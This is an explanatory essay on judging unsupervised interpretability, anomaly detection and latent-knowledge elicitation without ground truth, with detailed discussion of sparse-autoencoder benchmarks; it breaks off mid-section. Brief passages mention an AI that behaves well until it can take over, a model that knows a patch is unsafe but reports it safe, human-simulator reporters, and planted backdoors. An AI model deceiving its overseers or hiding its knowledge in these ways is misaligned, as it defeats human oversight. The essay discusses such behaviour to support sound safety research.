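# Judging discoveries that have no labels: validation in unsupervised interpretability, anomaly detection and latent knowledge elicitation

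## Three fields that search without an answer key

Unsupervised interpretability, mechanistic anomaly detection and latent knowledge elicitation are three areas of research into what happens inside trained neural networks. Interpretability researchers look for a network's features, which are the properties it represents and computes with. Researchers in mechanistic anomaly detection try to flag inputs for which a network reaches its output through an unusual internal process. Those working on elicitation try to recover what a network has inferred about the world, whether or not its output reports it. Researchers in all three areas lack ground truth, a set of correct answers against which to score their findings.

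As a running example, suppose a software company uses a language model to review patches, and the model answers "safe" or "unsafe" for each one. An interpretability researcher asks what the model detects in the code, which might include the programming language or whether the patch touches passwords. An anomaly detection researcher asks whether the model reached a particular "safe" answer the way it normally does. A researcher working on latent knowledge elicitation worries that the model may represent a patch as dangerous but still answer "safe", for instance because its training rewarded answers that reviewers liked.

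### What the missing answers would be

For the interpretability researcher, ground truth would be a complete list of the features the model uses. It would describe the model, and the code only indirectly. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates the features that determine the correct label from those that influence a model's prediction. If the reviewing model relies on the name of the patch's author, that feature belongs on the list, even though it has nothing to do with security. Nobody has such a list, because the features were produced by training and not designed by anyone.

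In anomaly detection, an answer key would mark whether the model handled each input by its usual process or an unusual one. The input may look ordinary in either case. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates this with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Normally the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond is there. If a robber is going to swap in a good fake, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason, and a detector should notice. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner describes a working set-up with a trusted set of inputs, on which the model's behaviour is normal by assumption, and an untrusted set to sort. Jenner also concedes that the field has no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism. The cases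 people most want to catch, such as an AI that behaves well until it is in a position to take over, have not happened yet, so there are no real examples to collect.

Elicitation is a little easier to validate, since people can label the easy questions. But human evaluators would often get the hard questions wrong, as Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, and the hard questions are the reason for asking a model. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer truthful if it matches the world and honest if it is the answer the system itself holds most probable. An engineer who could label every patch correctly would still have no labels for what the system believes. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide once a system is capable enough and has enough information, but someone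 still has to establish that a given system has reached that point.

### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

As a language model reads a patch, it turns each piece of text into a long vector of numbers, then transforms that vector layer by layer. These vectors are called activations. Most methods in all three fields assume that a feature, such as "touches passwords", corresponds to a direction in activation space and is present to the degree that the vector points that way. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) pairs this assumption with a second one, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions. This benefits the network if the features are rarely active at the same time, because they then interfere only occasionally.

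With labels, finding a direction is easy. A researcher collects patches that do and don't touch passwords and fits a probe, a small classifier on the activations. A typical probe computes $\sigma(\theta \cdot x + b)$, where $x$ is the activation, $\theta$ the direction, $b$ an offset, and $\sigma$ a function that maps the result to between 0 and 1. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) showed that one can also fit a probe for truth without labels, by requiring it to treat a statement and its negation as opposites.

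The usual score for a probe or a detector is the AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Say a detector gives three anomalous patches the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two normal patches 0.6 and 0.2. The anomalous patch scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Computing the AUROC doesn't require a threshold, but it does require knowing which patches were anomalous. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), for example, researchers fitted a detector without any anomalous examples and could still compute its AUROC, because they had trained the models to answer wrongly on cue.

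Where nobody knows which features to look for, the standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and it learns the dictionary from unlabelled activations. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

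The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation $x$ by a matrix, adds an offset, and sets every negative result to zero. The entries of $h$ are the SAE's latents, of which there are many more than $x$ has numbers. The decoder, in the next line, adds up the columns of $W_D$, each weighted by its latent, to produce a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which charges for reconstruction error and, at a rate $\lambda$, for the total size of the latents. That charge pushes most of them to zero. (Implementations hold the columns of $W_D$ at a fixed length, since otherwise training could shrink the latents and stretch the columns to match, which would dodge the penalty.)

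This loss has no term for the model's features. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly by storing a copy of each, which would explain nothing.

### Why more data does not settle it

An old problem in statistics shows why the right features may not emerge on their own, even from a large number of activations.

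Take two independent sources, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each with a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. A researcher sees only two mixtures of them, $x = As$, and wants the sources back. The joint density of the sources is

$$p(s_1, s_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi} \exp\left(-\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{2}\right),$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. A scatter plot of the sources is a round cloud, and a round cloud looks the same after a turn through any angle. So the rotated pair

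$$t_1 = s_1\cos\theta + s_2\sin\theta, \qquad t_2 = -s_1\sin\theta + s_2\cos\theta$$

is again a pair of independent standard Gaussians. If the researcher builds the opposite rotation into the mixing matrix, $t_1$ and $t_2$ account for the data exactly as well as $s_1$ and $s_2$ do. At 45 degrees each supposed source is an equal blend of both real ones. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, add a counting argument. Covariances fix a zero-mean Gaussian completely, and two observed variables supply only three of them (two variances and one covariance), while the mixing matrix has four unknown entries. The angle is what's left over.

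An added assumption can break the tie. If the sources are uniform rather than Gaussian, the cloud is a square, and a tilted square looks different from the original. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) collects the proofs that independent non-Gaussian sources can be recovered in the standard linear setting, up to their order, scale, sign and an additive shift. The non-Gaussian assumption is fairly easy to justify because the data can provide evidence for it. Gaussian sources mixed linearly can only give Gaussian data, so visibly non-Gaussian data rule out the possibility that all the sources are Gaussian.

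That reassurance does not hold when the mixing can be nonlinear. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved the general form of the problem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018; published at a machine learning conference in 2019). Disentanglement is the attempt to train a network whose internal coordinates each track one factor behind the data, such as an object's position or colour. The theorem shows that for any two or more independent factors $z$ with density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$, infinitely many invertible functions $f$ preserve the distribution of the factors but mix them completely. Formally, $\partial f_i / \partial u_j \neq 0$ almost everywhere for every $i$ and $j$, so changing any one original factor changes all of the new ones. Since $z$ and $f(z)$ can generate identical observations, the observations alone cannot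 determine which set is real, and a representation that separates one set must mix the other. This is true even for uniform factors, whose square distribution would be visibly tilted by a rotation, because a nonlinear $f$ can mix them while leaving the square unchanged. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that infinite data would not help either.

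The theorem concerns arbitrary data, and Locatello and colleagues noted that real data may have structure a method can exploit. They also called the result perhaps unsurprising, since Hyvärinen and Pajunen had shown something similar in 1999. Their experiments are in some ways more discouraging. The team trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven image datasets with known true factors. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the team found no way to identify good models without the labels.

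SAEs add the assumption of sparsity. In the two-source example, suppose each source is zero most of the time, so the cloud becomes a cross along the axes. Rotating the point (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, −0.71), which raises the sum of its absolute values from 1 to 1.41 and requires two active latents instead of one. The sparsity penalty in the SAE's loss is therefore lower for the true axes than for rotated ones.

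When there are more latents than dimensions, one activation may also have several codes, even if the dictionary is fixed. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical condition that rules this out. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, equals zero. If the spark is greater than $2m$, no activation has two different codes with $m$ or fewer active latents. Subtracting one such code from the other would give a weighted sum of at most $2m$ columns that equals zero, which is impossible under this condition.

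SAEs also have to learn the dictionary, which makes matters worse. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different latents on the same inputs. It also proves that the codes are nearly unique under extra conditions. One is that the columns active on observed inputs are close to perpendicular, which can be measured on a trained SAE. Another is that no two features always occur together. If every patch that touches passwords also touches the login page, an SAE doesn't need to separate the two to reconstruct its inputs well.

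A sparsity penalty can also favor the wrong features. Karvonen and colleagues give the case where one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". An SAE with a latent for each would need two active latents for every pig. If it instead learns "pig" and "mammal other than pig", it needs only one, so the penalty favors that pair. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that, for SAEs in general, a failed assumption does not show up as a failed reconstruction. Sparsity does select an answer, but whether that answer matches the model's own features depends on how those features behave, which nobody knows.

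Anomaly detection has the same underdetermination. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, observe that there are infinitely many ways to split off 5% of a distribution as outliers. For a bell curve, one could take both tails, one tail, or a thin slice around the mean. Density depends on the coordinates, so it can't justify the usual choice of the tails as the low-density region. Under an invertible change of variable $f$, the density at a point becomes $p(x)/|f'(x)|$, and a suitable $f$ makes it flat, so that no point has lower density than any other. Successive layers of a network are, roughly, different coordinates for the same input, so a detector built on activations has the same problem. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) uses learning theory to reach a compatible result, that no guarantee holds for all distributions,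 even when AUROC is the measure of success.

In latent knowledge elicitation, Christiano and colleagues imagine training a "reporter" to answer questions from a model's internals, using only cases that humans can label. The reporter could become a direct translator, which reads off what the model represents, or a human simulator, which works out what a human would conclude from the visible evidence. If the labels contain no mistakes, both give the same answers on every training case and have identical loss. They can differ on cases that humans would misjudge, such as a patch whose flaw no reviewer can see. Friedl and colleagues formalised this as a theorem. If the evaluator is always right during training but errs somewhere outside it, and the training procedure has no preference among equally capable systems, then training may produce the simulator. The theorem would not apply to a procedure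 that inspected systems' internals and favoured honest ones, but designing such a procedure would require knowing how to recognise honesty from those internals.

### Four kinds of check

Since the data can't choose, researchers look for evidence from elsewhere, and they have broadly four ways of getting it.

Researchers can plant a structure so that they know the right answer. To test an SAE, they build artificial activations out of chosen directions, and to test an anomaly detector, they plant a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Knowing the answer lets them score a method exactly. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for instance, defines full recovery as latents that equal the true features, though they may be in a different order and include spare latents that stay at zero. This definition can be applied only when the true features are known.

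Causal intervention works on the model as it is. A researcher removes the supposed "touches passwords" direction from the activations and checks whether the model stops reacting to passwords but otherwise behaves as before. The results can differ from what correlation suggests. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes dictionary directions that never became active for a feature but could still steer it.

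A stand-in task is a labelled task used in place of an unlabelled one. Elicitation researchers test their methods on questions with agreed answers and hope the results hold for questions without them. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual datasets make the methods look better than they are. These datasets often have balanced true and false examples, a definite answer to every question, and no feature more conspicuous than truth. When the researchers built datasets without these properties, no technique performed reliably well on them.

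Consistency checks use no labels. They test whether results obey logic, agree with one another, or stay the same when the analysis is repeated. Nelson and colleagues consider an SAE successful if two independent training runs produce nearly the same dictionary and codes, because agreement with the true concepts is impossible to evaluate.

Researchers developed each of these checks for particular problems, so a check that works in one field may not work in a neighbouring one. A check transfers if its results stay informative in the new field under assumptions that researchers can test there. If it depends on a new assumption that is as hard to check as the original claim, it only moves the problem to that assumption.

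Interpreting a failed check can require fewer assumptions than interpreting a passed one. Suppose a researcher applies the repeat-run test used for SAEs to a probe for truth. If ten runs give ten different directions, at most one can be the model's representation of truth, and that conclusion needs almost no assumptions. If all ten agree, the result shows that the direction is stable. But a direction that tracked what human reviewers would say might be just as stable, so treating agreement as success assumes that the probe has already distinguished truth from what reviewers would say, which is what the researcher needed to establish.

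Planted backdoors raise the same difficulty for anomaly detection. Researchers can tell whether a detector caught a backdoor because they put it there. That result applies to a model that turns on its users unprompted only if the two mechanisms are alike, and Jenner gives a reason they might differ. Training explicitly teaches the backdoored model its bad behaviour, whereas a scheming model would show it for the first time in use. Among the reasons not to do this research, Jenner lists the possibility that every benchmark with known answers is a poor proxy for the realistic case, and that it might be hard to find out whether this is so.

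## Planted features: testing sparse autoencoders on synthetic activations

Researchers who train an SAE on synthetic activations built from planted features can count exactly how many of those features it recovers. How far this result applies to SAEs trained on real models depends on how the synthetic activations differ from real ones.

### Toy models of superposition

The method grew out of a question about networks rather than SAEs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, asked whether a network would in fact store more features than it has dimensions. They had no ground truth for the features of a real network, so they invented some. Each input was a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each number was zero with probability $S$ and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. A tiny network had to compress the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then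 reproduce it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction in which the network stores feature $i$. The loss weighted errors on some features more than errors on others, because some features matter more to a real task.

With five features and two dimensions, how many features the network stored depended on how often they were active. When they were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

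The pentagon works because the network can remove the interference from a single active feature. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31, while the others are 144 degrees apart and have a cosine of −0.81. If the directions have length 1 and one feature is active at strength 1, the network computes 0.31 for the two neighbouring features and −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and a slightly negative offset $b$ removes the 0.31s. Two features active together can still cause errors, but at 90% sparsity only about 8% of inputs have more than one of the five features active.

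Elhage and colleagues suggested that researchers could find such directions afterwards by applying sparse coding to the activations, which is what SAEs try to do. They also asked how realistic their toy models were and how anyone could tell. Their best evidence was that the models' behaviour matched what people had already seen in real networks, such as neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts. They expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure about the pentagons.

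### 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions

Most earlier tests of SAEs on synthetic data used dictionaries only about twice as large as the number of dimensions, while SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. They built each activation as

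$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is a random direction of length 1, $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is a random strength, usually not far from 1. About 20 features are active at a time.

The team ran two versions. In the simpler one, every feature is active with probability 0.00625. In the other, the rates have a long tail like the one researchers see in real SAEs, from about one sample in 16 down to about one in 300,000. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, which matched the true number of features and the average number active per sample. This favored the SAEs, since someone working on a real model knows neither number.

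The team used two scores. Explained variance measures reconstruction:

$$\text{Explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2}$$

It is 1 if the SAE reproduces every activation perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. The recovery score is the cosine between a planted feature and the closest column of the decoder:

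$$\text{Recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \frac{\langle f_i, W_j^{\text{dec}}\rangle}{\|f_i\|_2\,\|W_j^{\text{dec}}\|_2}$$

The four SAE designs tested differ mainly in how they keep most latents at zero. TopK keeps the 20 largest latents for each activation. BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch, so the average is 20 but individual activations can use more or fewer. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs train nested portions of the dictionary, each of which has to reconstruct the activation by itself.

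With equal firing rates, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance, and only 3 of the 3,200 features had a recovery score above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly, but TopK recovered 99.9%.

An SAE can reconstruct two thirds of the variance from the wrong directions because a decent reconstruction is easy with so many directions in so few dimensions. If its dictionary were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, unrelated to the planted ones, the closest to any given activation would typically have a cosine of about 0.35 with it. One latent in that direction would account for about 0.35², or 12%, of the activation's squared length. If the SAE kept adding the direction closest to what was left over, it would account for most of the activation by the twentieth latent. A real SAE picks its latents in one step and less efficiently, but it can also adjust its dictionary.

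TopK's success shows that the planted directions could be recovered from the activations, so the other designs missed directions that could be found. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK does better because its hard limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. That may be right, but it is a little odd, because the limit doesn't quite fit the data: the true number of active features varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. BatchTopK should be better able to match that variation.

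When the planted features fired at long-tailed rates, all four sparse autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7 to 9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most frequent.

These percentages count every feature equally. If the recovered features were exactly the most frequent ones, the top 8% would account for about 55% of all activity under this distribution, and the top 43% for almost 99%. Measured by activity, TopK would then have missed very little. The rare features matter if someone is using the SAE to look for a mechanism that operates once in 100,000 patches, but not if they only want a summary of what a patch-reviewing model usually attends to. An explained variance of 71% would not reveal that the SAE had missed such a mechanism.

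### Random parts in SAEs for real models

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real models, where they could no longer count recovered features. Researchers rely on indirect measures for such models, so the team tested how well an SAE could score on those measures when prevented from learning properly. They trained SAEs on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, along with three restricted versions. The first had a decoder frozen at random directions. The second had a decoder that started at random directions and could change during training, as long as each direction kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The third had a frozen random encoder, so chance determined which contexts each latent responded to. They trained the rest of each SAE as usual.

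The team used three measures besides explained variance. For interpretability, a language model describes a latent based on text that strongly activates it. A separate copy of the model then uses the description to predict which of 100 new passages activate the latent, and its accuracy is the score. For sparse probing, the researchers pick the latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive sentiment, from other text, then test how accurately that latent alone identifies the concept. For causal editing, they encode the model's activation for "Paris", replace some of the latents with values from "Tokyo", and decode the result. The edit succeeds if the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

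The best handicapped version came close to the fully trained SAE on all three: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But it was not the same version each time. The nearly frozen decoder got the interpretability and editing scores, and the completely frozen decoder got the probing score. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma, averaged over three training runs:

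| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Training does help. Across both models and all the handicapped versions, the fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in 30 of 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 and better editing in 20. But the gaps are much smaller than one would expect if these measures depended heavily on having learned the right features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs can probe well simply because they are large. The Gemma SAEs have 73,728 latents, and with that many, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

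The nearly frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 lets each direction move by up to 37 degrees. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the probability that this lets a latent line up exactly with a given feature is below $10^{-315}$. Partial alignment is much easier. A direction that starts perpendicular to a feature and moves the full 37 degrees towards it reaches a cosine of 0.6 with that feature, whereas two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. An SAE like that could have learned quite a lot about the model's features. The team also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which caps this kind of alignment at about 0.31. The SAE kept most of its score, with editing falling from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing from 0.66 to 0.64.

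The case against the editing measure is stronger on Llama, where on one layer it barely distinguished a fully trained SAE from a useless one. One SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance, and its probing accuracy was exactly 0.5, which is chance. It still scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same design. This is presumably because the score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves other facts, and an edit that does nothing preserves them all.

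A high score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reaches a similar conclusion by randomising the model instead of the SAE. But trained SAEs may still have found the features. One SAE may pass a probing test because it has a latent for sentiment, and another because one of its many random latents happens to correlate with sentiment, and the test doesn't distinguish these cases. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the evaluation methods, not passing a verdict on SAEs.

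On other measures the difference can be larger. *SAE-Audit* (2026) compared SAE features with random directions as detectors of labelled attributes of clinical trials. It used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases detected):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

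For each attribute, the researchers chose the best single feature on half the trials and scored it on the other half. SAE features averaged 0.399 and random directions 0.221. But in predicting the number of participants, a probe on SAE features did no better than one on all 408 random directions.

The weakness of the measures also undermines one of Korznikov and colleagues' own conclusions. On Gemma, handicapped TopK SAEs scored close to fully trained ones, as with the other designs. The team infers that TopK's lead on planted features was an artifact of the simplified data. That may be true, but if these measures can't detect whether an SAE has recovered the model's features, they can't show that TopK failed to recover them. TopK could be much better than BatchTopK on real models, and the scores might still look the same.

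### SynthSAEBench

The planted features in that experiment were independent of one another, whereas real ones often occur together or imply one another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, provide a larger set of planted features with relationships like these. Their standard generator works as follows:

1. It draws 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions and pushes them slightly apart. A typical direction then has a cosine of about 0.15, ignoring sign, with its closest neighbour.
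2. It gives each feature a firing rate. The rates are Zipfian, meaning that they fall off as a power of the feature's rank, as word frequencies do. The most common feature has a rate of 40% and the rarest 0.05%.
3. For each sample, it draws one Gaussian number per feature and activates the feature if the number exceeds a threshold. A feature with a rate of 2.5%, for example, has a threshold of 1.96. The Gaussian numbers are correlated, so some features tend to fire together.
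4. It draws a strength for each active feature, usually around 4 or 5.
5. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A feature can fire only if its parent does, and only one child of a given parent can fire at a time. "Dog" and "bird" both require "animal", for instance, but exclude each other. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's. (The generator raises the rates beforehand to make up for the features that this step switches off.)
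6. It multiplies each active direction by its strength and adds them all up, along with a constant offset. On average 34 features are active.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they think SAEs for language models are always too small as well. An SAE this small cannot recover every feature, so they score the latents it has. One score pairs latents with features one to one and averages the pairs' cosine similarities. This is stricter than taking the closest latent for each feature, which can count one latent several times. The other score treats each latent as a detector for the feature it most resembles and computes the F1, which tests when the latent fires as well as its direction.

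The best SAE design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88, while supervised probes that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained with the true labels averaged 0.974. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the probes covered the 4,096 most frequent features and each had its own tuned threshold, whereas each SAE was scored on whichever features its latents matched. Still, the probe results show that a linear classifier can read the features from the activations. They don't show that any method could find the same features without labels, as an SAE has to.

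Matryoshka SAEs achieved this despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance of any design, but their latents scored poorly. They choose latents one at a time. At each step, they find the direction closest to the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat the process on what remains.

To see why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. More overlap lowered the explained variance for the other designs but raised it for Matching Pursuit, even though its scores on both measures of feature quality fell. Much as with the random dictionary described earlier, a crowded space always contains a direction close to the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. A method that searches for that direction step by step can keep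 improving the reconstruction with latents unrelated to the planted features. Someone who chose between designs by explained variance alone would have picked Matching Pursuit, and would have been more confident the more the features overlapped.

Correlation between features has a similar but milder effect. Stronger correlation raised the explained variance of most designs and slightly lowered F1, probably because an SAE can save latents by merging features that often occur together.

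The ranking of SAE designs is less settled than the gap between reconstruction and recovery. Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on SynthSAEBench and scored them by the average cosine between each true feature and the closest latent. With 20 latents active, TopK scored 0.64, JumpReLU 0.44, BatchTopK 0.32 and Matryoshka 0.31. Matryoshka had ranked first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests. The two teams used different scores and training settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had modified Matryoshka's training to reduce the number of latents that almost never fire and didn't test plain TopK. It seems that a planted test can precisely measure how well a particular trained SAE did, but a claim about a whole design still depends on how carefully somebody tuned it.

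*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the known answers in SynthSAEBench to audit the scores that researchers apply to SAEs for real models.

### From planted features to real ones

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test. Its features are linear directions by construction, yet every SAE design still falls short. Nonlinear features therefore can't explain these failures, as people often suggest they may when SAEs do badly on real models. They argue that an SAE that fails under the conditions it was designed for is unlikely to work on a real model.

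This works if real features are at least as hard to find as planted ones. They probably are harder in some respects, since they may be nonlinear and have more complicated relationships. But they could be easier in others, because a network might keep its features apart in ways that a generator placing directions at random does not. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks often gave perpendicular directions to features that occurred together, which reduces interference where it would do the most damage. If large models do the same, their features may be easier for SAEs to find than features with random directions.

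The number of dimensions matters as well. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic version of their experiment would only be more difficult, because it would include correlations. It would presumably also have more than 100 dimensions. By Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's formula, a typical direction among 3,200 random ones in 100 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.37 with its closest neighbour. They estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would need about a billion features to reach even 0.15. A result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, points the same way. Elhage and colleagues cite it in the form

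$$m = \Omega\left(k \log \frac{n}{k}\right),$$

which means that recovering $k$ active features out of $n$ takes a number of dimensions $m$ at least proportional to $k \log(n/k)$. For Korznikov and colleagues' data, $20 \ln(3200/20)$ is about 101, and there are 100 dimensions. For SynthSAEBench, $34 \ln(16384/34)$ is about 210, and there are 768. The formula leaves out a constant, so neither figure marks a definite limit, but the smaller experiment is clearly the more cramped of the two.

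I would therefore put more weight on the failures in SynthSAEBench than on BatchTopK's 3 out of 3,200.

Its features overlap about as much as those of a real model might. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, firing rates and depth of the hierarchy, and the results still broadly showed that Matryoshka SAEs had better latents while Matching Pursuit SAEs had better reconstructions. A failure that persists across these settings is less likely to come from one unlucky choice of setting.

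Success on planted features is much harder to interpret. TopK's recovery fell from 99.9% of the features to 43% when Korznikov and colleagues changed only the firing rates. To predict which figure is closer to TopK's performance on a real model, we would need to know how often that model's features fire, but the SAE is meant to find those features in the first place. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how many features a language model has, how strongly these correlate, how deep the hierarchy goes or how much they overlap, so they can't check the generator's settings against a real model. They also warn that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to include.

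Every generator described here also assumes that a feature is a single direction with a strength. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a curved feature may not fit this format. For example, the days of the week might lie on a circle, and an SAE could cover the circle with several latents, none of which is the feature itself. Even a perfect score on SynthSAEBench would not show how an SAE handles curved features.

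Another limitation of planted activations is that no network uses them. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* notes that researchers usually count a feature as recovered if some latent points in nearly the same direction, without testing whether the latent has the effect it should. Researchers can't run that test in SynthSAEBench because it has no downstream model whose output could change.

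Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend their benchmark, SynthSAEBench, mainly on the grounds that it reproduces patterns already seen in SAEs for real models. Matryoshka SAEs do well on probing despite poor reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on probing. Supervised probes beat SAEs. Allowing more latents to fire raises recall and lowers precision. BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well. They conclude that results on the benchmark transfer to real models.

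The five matching patterns give the generator some support, since one that got them all wrong would be hard to take seriously. But the patterns were known in advance, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU's settings to work well on the synthetic data, which helped produce at least one of the matches. Several of the patterns also involve indirect scores on which random SAEs can do nearly as well as trained ones. And the patterns mostly concern how designs rank against each other. A benchmark could get that ranking right and still be far off about what share of a real model's features any design finds.

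A more demanding test would check whether other assumptions produce the same patterns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose something similar, which is to build generators on rival theories of how networks represent features and compare how SAEs train on each of them with how they train on real models. If a generator with curved features also reproduced all five patterns, the match would no longer favour linear features. If it didn't, that would be some evidence for linear features that doesn't depend on assuming them.

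## Repeat runs and untrained networks as controls

When there are no planted features to recover, researchers can train an SAE twice and check whether the same features appear both times. If the runs differ only in the random seed that sets the SAE's starting weights, a feature that appears in only one run depends partly on chance.

Latent 12 in one SAE need not correspond to latent 12 in another, so comparing two SAEs requires matching their latents first. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder directions, which determine when a latent fires, and the decoder directions, which are what the latent adds to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner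 in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two SAEs, each with about 32,000 latents, shared only 42% of them, even though both were trained on the same layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

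Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and for SAEs that allowed more latents to be active at once, and it increased with longer training. ReLU SAEs with the usual sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. This may partly explain why earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a language model could predict its activity from that description with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of about 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, but that people shouldn't treat it as a list of the features a model truly uses.

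### The case for measuring consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the field should treat consistency as an essential criterion for SAEs. If a feature disappears in the next run, nobody can reuse its label or replicate an experiment that steers the model with it. They propose a score that averages the similarity between matched decoder directions:

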